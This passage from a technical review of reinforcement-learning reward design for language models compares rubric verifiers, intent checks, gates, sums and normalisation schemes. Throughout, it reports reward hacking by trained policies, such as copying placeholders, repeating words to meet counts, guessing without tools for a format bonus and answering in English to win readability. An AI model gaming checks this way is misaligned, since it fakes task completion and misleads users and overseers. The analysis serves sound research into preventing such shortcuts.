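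A better verifier solves only part of the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 7-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Although the criteria were written for each prompt, the answers became less relevant, probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Adding one more fact might satisfy another criterion and rarely lowers the score. The answers came to resemble those of the model that Wu and colleagues trained without the relevance reward, which were also long, complete and full of material that the question didn't call for.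 Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. Reweighting the criteria and training again would test the explanation.

Some criteria in prompt-specific rubrics are, in practice, independent of the prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that the response should advise the user to consult a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy it by ending every medical answer with the same stock sentence. Criteria that reward such disclaimers had 8.4% of the weight.

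Because a rubric consists of separate claims, developers can test it in ways that a single overall score doesn't allow. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes deleting the passage that earned credit for a criterion and grading the response again. Sometimes the verifier still gives the credit, which shows that it wasn't relying on the passage. Removing credit for absent content can change the sign of a response's GRPO advantage, so one wrongly credited criterion can make training reinforce a response it should have discouraged.

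Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective criteria before training begins, while *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. Dropping criteria at random probably does little to correct an imbalance like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, because the remaining criteria still mostly reward adding content.

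### IntentCheck and trap instructions

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes work, and a rubric can leave out the main point. *IFDECORATOR* instead asks an LLM judge one general question, whether the response does what the instruction was for. It calls the judge's decision IntentCheck and rewards a response only if it passes both IntentCheck and the constraint checks. The judge reads a version of the instruction without the strict constraints, such as word counts, so its decision, like CALIF's likelihood score, concerns only the request itself.

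IntentCheck mainly measures whether a response attempts and completes the task, but its judge's instructions are broader than its name suggests. The judge checks whether the response meets the instruction's objectives and is logically coherent, complete and safe. Failing any of these means a "no", and partial fulfilment counts as failure. A "no" could therefore also mean that the response contradicts itself or seems unsafe, so a developer has to read the judge's written checklist to find out why it failed.

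The judge has no stored answers, so it can check correctness only against its own knowledge. For this reason, the developers removed mathematics, coding and reasoning problems from the training data. Leaving them in reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score by 4.4 points and its average on 12 general benchmarks by 4.8.

To measure shortcuts, *IFDECORATOR* uses a separate set of trap instructions that tempt a model to satisfy the checks without doing the task. For example, one asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in such brackets as an illustration. A model that returns the illustration has taken the bait. Code looks for four patterns:

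| Pattern | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Format marker | Copies a placeholder instead of replacing it with content |
| List format | Produces list entries that contain nothing useful |
| Repetition | Repeats a character or word to reach a required count, as in "p p p" |
| Structural delimiter | Copies section markers instead of writing the sections |

The shortcut rate is the share of trap instructions whose responses match at least one pattern. The results never affect the reward, so training can't optimize the policy to avoid detection by this test.

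In a run without IntentCheck, the model took a particularly bad shortcut. The prompt contained a passage about sport in Plymouth, asked which British Basketball League team was based there, and required at least two placeholders in square brackets. The passage named the Plymouth Raiders, but the model wrote that Plymouth was very proud to have [team] play at [place] in [city]. The response is on topic and passes the check, but it leaves out the team's name, which the user had asked for.

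With IntentCheck, the shortcut rate fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. The paper doesn't state which run the first figure comes from or how many trap instructions there were, so the precision of the comparison is hard to judge. When training used only programmatic checks, the rate peaked at 65.74%. That suggests a much larger benefit, although comparing against a peak favors IntentCheck. Adding a KL penalty without IntentCheck left the rate high. The 7-billion-parameter model still learned to follow constraints with IntentCheck, as its IFEval score rose from 72.6 to 83.7.

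The remaining 7.60% was measured on instructions designed to provoke shortcuts, so the rate on normal prompts could be lower. The code also counts only four patterns that the developers had already noticed, so it would miss other failures, such as a fluent paragraph about the Dead Sea. Some of the remaining shortcuts may predate training, while others may have got past the judge, and the two causes would need different remedies.

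Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did most of the judging. It ran IntentCheck, graded constraints that code can't check, such as tone, and generated the training instructions. If it misinterprets a type of request, the same error can affect all three. It also graded some of the evaluations, including WildBench, a test on real user requests, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.3 to 30.7. A policy trained on this judge's scores would be expected to do well there. GPT-4o graded FollowBench, a test of increasingly complex constraints, where the score rose less, from 52.0 to 56.1.

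When a 7-billion-parameter model replaced the larger judge, shortcuts fell almost as much, but the policy's average on the general benchmarks dropped by 2.3 points instead of rising by 0.2. Even a weak judge can apparently recognise a row of empty placeholders, so a low shortcut rate is poor evidence that a judge would also catch a well-written reply to a slightly different question.

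## Whether answering should be added to the other terms or be a condition for them

Even an accurate relevance term may not keep responses relevant, because some ways of combining the reward terms let a policy make up for a low relevance score with high scores on the other terms.

For the question about the sea, suppose the reward has three property checks, for toxicity, repetition and language, and one check of whether the reply answers the question. Each check is worth a quarter of a point. The designer could add the four scores, count the other three only if the reply answers the question, or give 1 point only if the reply passes all four checks.

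| Reply | Sum | Answering as a gate | Every check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer that passes everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer with one sentence repeated | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Remark about morning walks | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If answering the prompt is added to the other terms, the remark about walks, which doesn't answer it, gets the same score as a correct answer with one small fault. Making answering a condition for the other terms scores the correct answer higher. If a response must pass every check to earn any reward, both score 0.

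In GRPO, if every reply in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Suppose a group contains the remark about walks and three correct answers that each repeat a sentence. The sum gives all four replies 0.75, and requiring every check gives them all 0, so neither rule produces a training signal. With the gate, the remark gets an advantage of −1.73 and each answer gets +0.58.

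### Learning signal and grader error

People who favour adding the terms point out that partial success still earns some reward. Suppose a policy passes each of four checks half the time, independently. On average, one response in 16 passes them all. If a response must pass every check to earn any reward, about 60% of groups of 8 contain no successful response and give no learning signal. With a sum, a group gives no signal only if all eight responses get the same score, which happens in fewer than one group in a thousand.

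A gate on answering alone gives no training signal only when all the responses answer and tie on the other checks, or when none of them answers. In the second case, the signal from a sum may do harm. If a prompt is too hard for the policy and one of four non-answers is cleaner than the rest, the sum gives the clean one an advantage of +1.73, which trains the policy to produce cleaner non-answers. With the gate, all four get a reward of 0, so none has an advantage over the others.

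Chang and colleagues had a version of this problem when they trained *Rufus-Air* to search the web. Their reward included a bonus for putting the final answer in a box, and the policy learned to earn it by guessing without using any tools. They removed the bonus, and the final reward had no positive term that a response could earn unconditionally.

Another argument for sums is that they reduce the penalty when the relevance check makes a mistake, though in GRPO this benefit can disappear. If the check wrongly rejects a perfect answer, the answer's reward drops to 0.75 with the sum but to 0 with the gate. But in a group of eight perfect answers with one wrongly rejected, GRPO gives the rejected answer an advantage of −2.65 under either rule, because it divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the reward gap. The sum reduces the penalty only if the responses also differ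 on other checks.

Leaving out the division would preserve the size of the gap. Chang and colleagues did this in their search stage, where an LLM judge gave partial credit and sometimes graded the same answer differently. They calculated that, with the division, a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beats the others by 1 point or by 0.1. In a paired test, scores on held-out questions at successive evaluations ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

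*GDPO* reports the opposite result for a model learning to call software tools. Its reward added a correctness score between −3 and 3 to a format score of 0 or 1. Without the division, correctness improved during training, but the model used the right format in 0% of test responses, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO. This is probably because the division enlarges format differences in groups where all the responses are equally correct. Without it, those differences stay small compared with differences in correctness. Leaving out the division to reduce noise may therefore also remove the effect of a small but useful term.

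A gate that withholds all reward unless a response answers the question stops the policy from trading relevance for cleanliness, but only if the gate's check is accurate. Chang and colleagues required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward, and they acknowledge that a model could answer from memory and make two irrelevant calls. Similarly, if a gate tested only whether a reply was on topic, the remark about the Dead Sea would still get its full score for cleanliness.

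### Published rewards

Many published rewards fall between a plain sum and a full conjunction. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) averages two scores. The first is 1 if a response passes every constraint that code can check, such as length or keywords. The second is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the response meets all the other constraints, such as content and style.

The table compares five rewards on a prompt with one checkable constraint worth 1 point, assuming that any relevance signal in a reward is correct for the irrelevant reply.

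| Reward | Passes the constraint but doesn't answer | Answers but fails the constraint | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average used by Peng and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mixed reward of Pyatkin and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CALIF, from Yoon and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| *IFDECORATOR* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Single-turn prompts of Chang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CALIF and the mixed reward both make reward conditional on the constraints rather than on answering the prompt. A response must pass at least one constraint check before its relevance can raise its reward. A full answer therefore gets no reward if it fails every check, even though an irrelevant response that passes one can still get some.

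*IFDECORATOR* requires a response to pass every constraint check and IntentCheck. Chang and colleagues also require a response to pass every check, but on their single-turn prompts none of the checks takes the request as input, so even requiring all of them can't ensure that the response answers it.

A conjunction also makes every criterion a requirement, so the designer has to choose the criteria carefully. Chang and colleagues normally listed only what a response had to do. When they added desirable but optional criteria, about ten per prompt, the policy wrote long, redundant responses to cover as many as possible.

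Designers can keep a conjunction from giving too little signal by selecting prompts of suitable difficulty. *IFDECORATOR* does this with a loop between two models. The first adds constraints to an instruction, along with ways to check them, and the second attempts the instruction several times. The first model adds more constraints if the second passes too often, and starts again if it passes too rarely, because the constraints may contradict each other. The loop keeps only prompts with a pass rate in a middle range, and it produced 3,625 training prompts.

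The loop measures the pass rate on the constraints before applying the intent check, so a prompt of medium difficulty could still produce very few responses that satisfy both the constraints and the intent check. Chang and colleagues also filtered their prompts, removing those that the policy passed more than 80% of the time and those that a stronger model failed four times in a row.

The results for the average show that partial credit doesn't always damage ordinary answers. When Peng and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 checkpoint from before its preference training, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. A distilled DeepSeek model's score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. They wrote most of their constraints by having a model describe features of existing answers, so an irrelevant reply would probably fail many of the constraints on content. They mention multiplying the two scores as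 an alternative, which would amount to requiring both, but they don't compare the two rules.

### Lower weights or a gate

*GDPO* contains a closer comparison between a sum and a gate. It trained reasoning models on mathematics problems with two rewards, one point for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward did not depend on the problem and was much easier to earn. When the two rewards were added with equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped.

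The obvious remedy is to reduce the weight on length. For a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often responses were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The developers then tried a gate, so that a response earned the length point only if its answer was correct. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, followed by results for AIME, where the untrained model went over the length limit most often:

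| Training of the 7B model | Average accuracy | Average share too long | AIME accuracy | AIME share too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, sum | 68.3 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, gate | 68.3 | 10.7 | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Separate normalisation, sum | 68.9 | 0.2 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Separate normalisation, gate | 70.3 | 4.9 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With plain GRPO, the gate recovered some of the accuracy lost on AIME, but average accuracy didn't improve and many more responses exceeded the length limit. The gate worked better when the developers normalised each reward separately, raising average accuracy by 1.4 points and AIME accuracy by 4.6. Responses still exceeded the limit more often, which makes sense because wrong answers no longer received any reward for being short.

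The gate also made the weights easier to use. With the gate, reducing the weight on length steadily increased the share of long responses, whereas without it the effect was erratic.

This experiment supports using a gate when one term matters more and is harder to earn. But its gate was correctness, which code could check against a stored answer, so the gate made few mistakes. For an open-ended request, an LLM judge or a reward model would have to decide whether a response passes the gate, and its errors could remove much of the benefit. The comparison also covers only one model, and the gains in average accuracy are small.

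### Normalising each term separately

The separate normalisation in that experiment rescales each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. With two responses, plain GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it passes one more check than the other or two more. Separate normalisation doubles the advantage when it passes two more. *GDPO* then rescales the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. On the tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO.

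In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method on a problem much closer to relevance. They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured the translation's accuracy. The other measured how easy the Japanese was to read, using only the output.

Under plain GRPO, one of the models learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it returned a simpler sentence in English. That reply scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. The model trained with separate normalisation did write Japanese, although it garbled the phrase about working from home. Its translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy, a total of 1.09. The untranslated reply therefore received the higher total reward, even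 though the accuracy score depended on the source text.

The scales of the two rewards explain this. Ichihara and colleagues show that, if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If one reward has a standard deviation of 5 and the other has 1, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

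The table shows the results for the three trained models. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model to the original.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, original | 0.66 | 0.70 | n/a |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, separate normalisation | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
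| Qwen, original | 0.67 | 0.66 | n/a |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, separate normalisation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, original | 0.65 | 0.67 | n/a |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, separate normalisation | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO reduced accuracy in all three models, and separate normalisation prevented this. The preference figures are harder to interpret, because the judge preferred the separately normalised Qwen model 88.8% of the time even though the model's two scores had hardly changed. The judge must have been responding to something the rewards didn't measure.

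Separate normalisation still lets a policy trade one term for another, and it penalises the rarer failure more, even if that failure is less serious. Suppose a group contains two remarks about walks, one correct answer with a repeated sentence, and one perfect answer. After separate normalisation with equal weights, each remark gets −0.42 and the repetitive answer gets −0.73. The method therefore protects relevance well while non-answers are rare, but less well once they become common. With answering as a gate, each remark gets −0.98 and the repetitive answer gets +0.70.

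The method can also amplify noise. If all the responses answer the question well and a judge's grades differ only by chance, normalisation gives those differences the same influence as real differences on another check.

### Limits and flattened scores

A designer can also fix the result instead of the weight. For example, the policy could maximise its score on the property checks subject to answering at least 95% of the time. The usual way to solve such a constrained problem is to add μ times the relevance score to the reward and adjust μ during training:

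μ_next = max(0, μ + η · (0.95 − share of responses that answer))

Here η is a small step size. The weight μ rises while the policy answers too rarely and falls once it answers often enough. In the earlier worked example, where answering lowered the score on the checks by half a point and the reference model answered 90% of the time, μ would settle at about 0.57 with β = 0.1. The designer wouldn't have to know in advance how much answering lowers the score.

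*Safe RLHF*, mentioned earlier for its model that refused and then discussed weapons, used this method to maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm. Human evaluators judged the model more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. We can't credit all of the improvement to the adjustable weight, because each round also used new preference data.

A limit of this kind applies to an average, so a policy could answer 95% of prompts overall while failing on nearly every question about one subject. The reward also remains a sum at any given moment, so while μ is too low, a clean non-answer can still score higher than a flawed answer in the same group.

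Flattening the scores at the top is another way to limit trade-offs. Suppose a reply has graded scores for relevance and style, with 0 as the borderline for each, and the designer replaces each score s with log σ(s), where σ is the logistic function. High scores then level off just below 0, while low scores keep falling:

| Reply | Relevance | Style | Plain sum | Sum after flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
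| Stylish but irrelevant | −4 | 4 | 0 | −4.04 |
| Borderline on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |

Taking the logarithm of each score before adding them flattens high scores, so excellent style can no longer make up for a lack of relevance. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this works like a softer version of requiring both style and relevance. Flattening does nothing useful for a pass-or-fail check, because the check has only two values and changing them is the same as changing its weight.

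Yoon and colleagues tried variants of CALIF that provide a rough test of flattening. Response quality fell much less when the likelihood bonus stayed constant above a minimum than when it kept rising. But only the constant bonus required a minimum, so levelling off may not explain the whole difference. The constant bonus also didn't preserve quality without CALIF's upper limit.

### CALIF and LLM-judge rewards

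Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a reward that used an LLM judge in place of the likelihood score. The judge graded each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was

r_judge = r_ver + α if r_ver is above 0 and the grade is above τ, otherwise r_ver

where r_ver and α are the same as in CALIF and τ is the judge's average grade over the training data. One version used the original model as its own judge, and the other used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model. The comparison covered 11 measures. Two came from IFBench and the other nine from three benchmarks that grade a wider range of requirements.

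CALIF scored highest on 10 of the 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 for Qwen3-4B with thinking. The table shows four of these measures. The FollowBench column gives the share of instructions for which a response met every constraint.

| Model and reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | FollowBench | ComplexBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 67.88 | 58.60 |
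| Tülu 3 8B, own judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 60.28 | 57.69 |
| Tülu 3 8B, stronger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 63.26 | 55.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 | 70.35 | 63.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, own judge | 39.33 | 5.23 | 69.96 | 61.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, stronger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 | 66.05 | 62.94 |

The judge rewards led to higher response quality than CALIF in three of the four comparisons, the exception being Tülu 3 acting as its own judge. This advantage is hard to interpret because the judges in training followed the same written instructions as the judge in the evaluation. The policies hadn't trained against the evaluation judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had trained on the same definition of a good answer, which may account for some of the advantage.

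The shared instructions can't explain why CALIF did better on most of the other measures. On FollowBench, both judge rewards left Tülu 3 below its original score of 65.27, while CALIF raised it. This is good evidence that a likelihood score can compete with judges of this size. The likelihood score also takes less compute, since it needs at most one extra pass through the reference model for each response, whereas a judge has to generate a grade. But some of the margins are very small. On Qwen3-4B, CALIF's lead in utility over the stronger judge is 0.22 points, less than the variation between evaluation runs. The count of 11 also exaggerates the amount of separate evidence, because seven of the measures come from two benchmarks.

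Another difference is that CALIF calculates its bounds separately for each prompt, whereas the judge reward used one threshold for all of them. As with the mixed reward, a single threshold may fail to separate the responses to a given prompt. Part of CALIF's lead could therefore come from setting bounds for each prompt rather than from using likelihood.

Both rewards in the experiment add a bonus for answering, though they use different methods to identify a good answer. The experiment doesn't test making answering a condition for the other terms.
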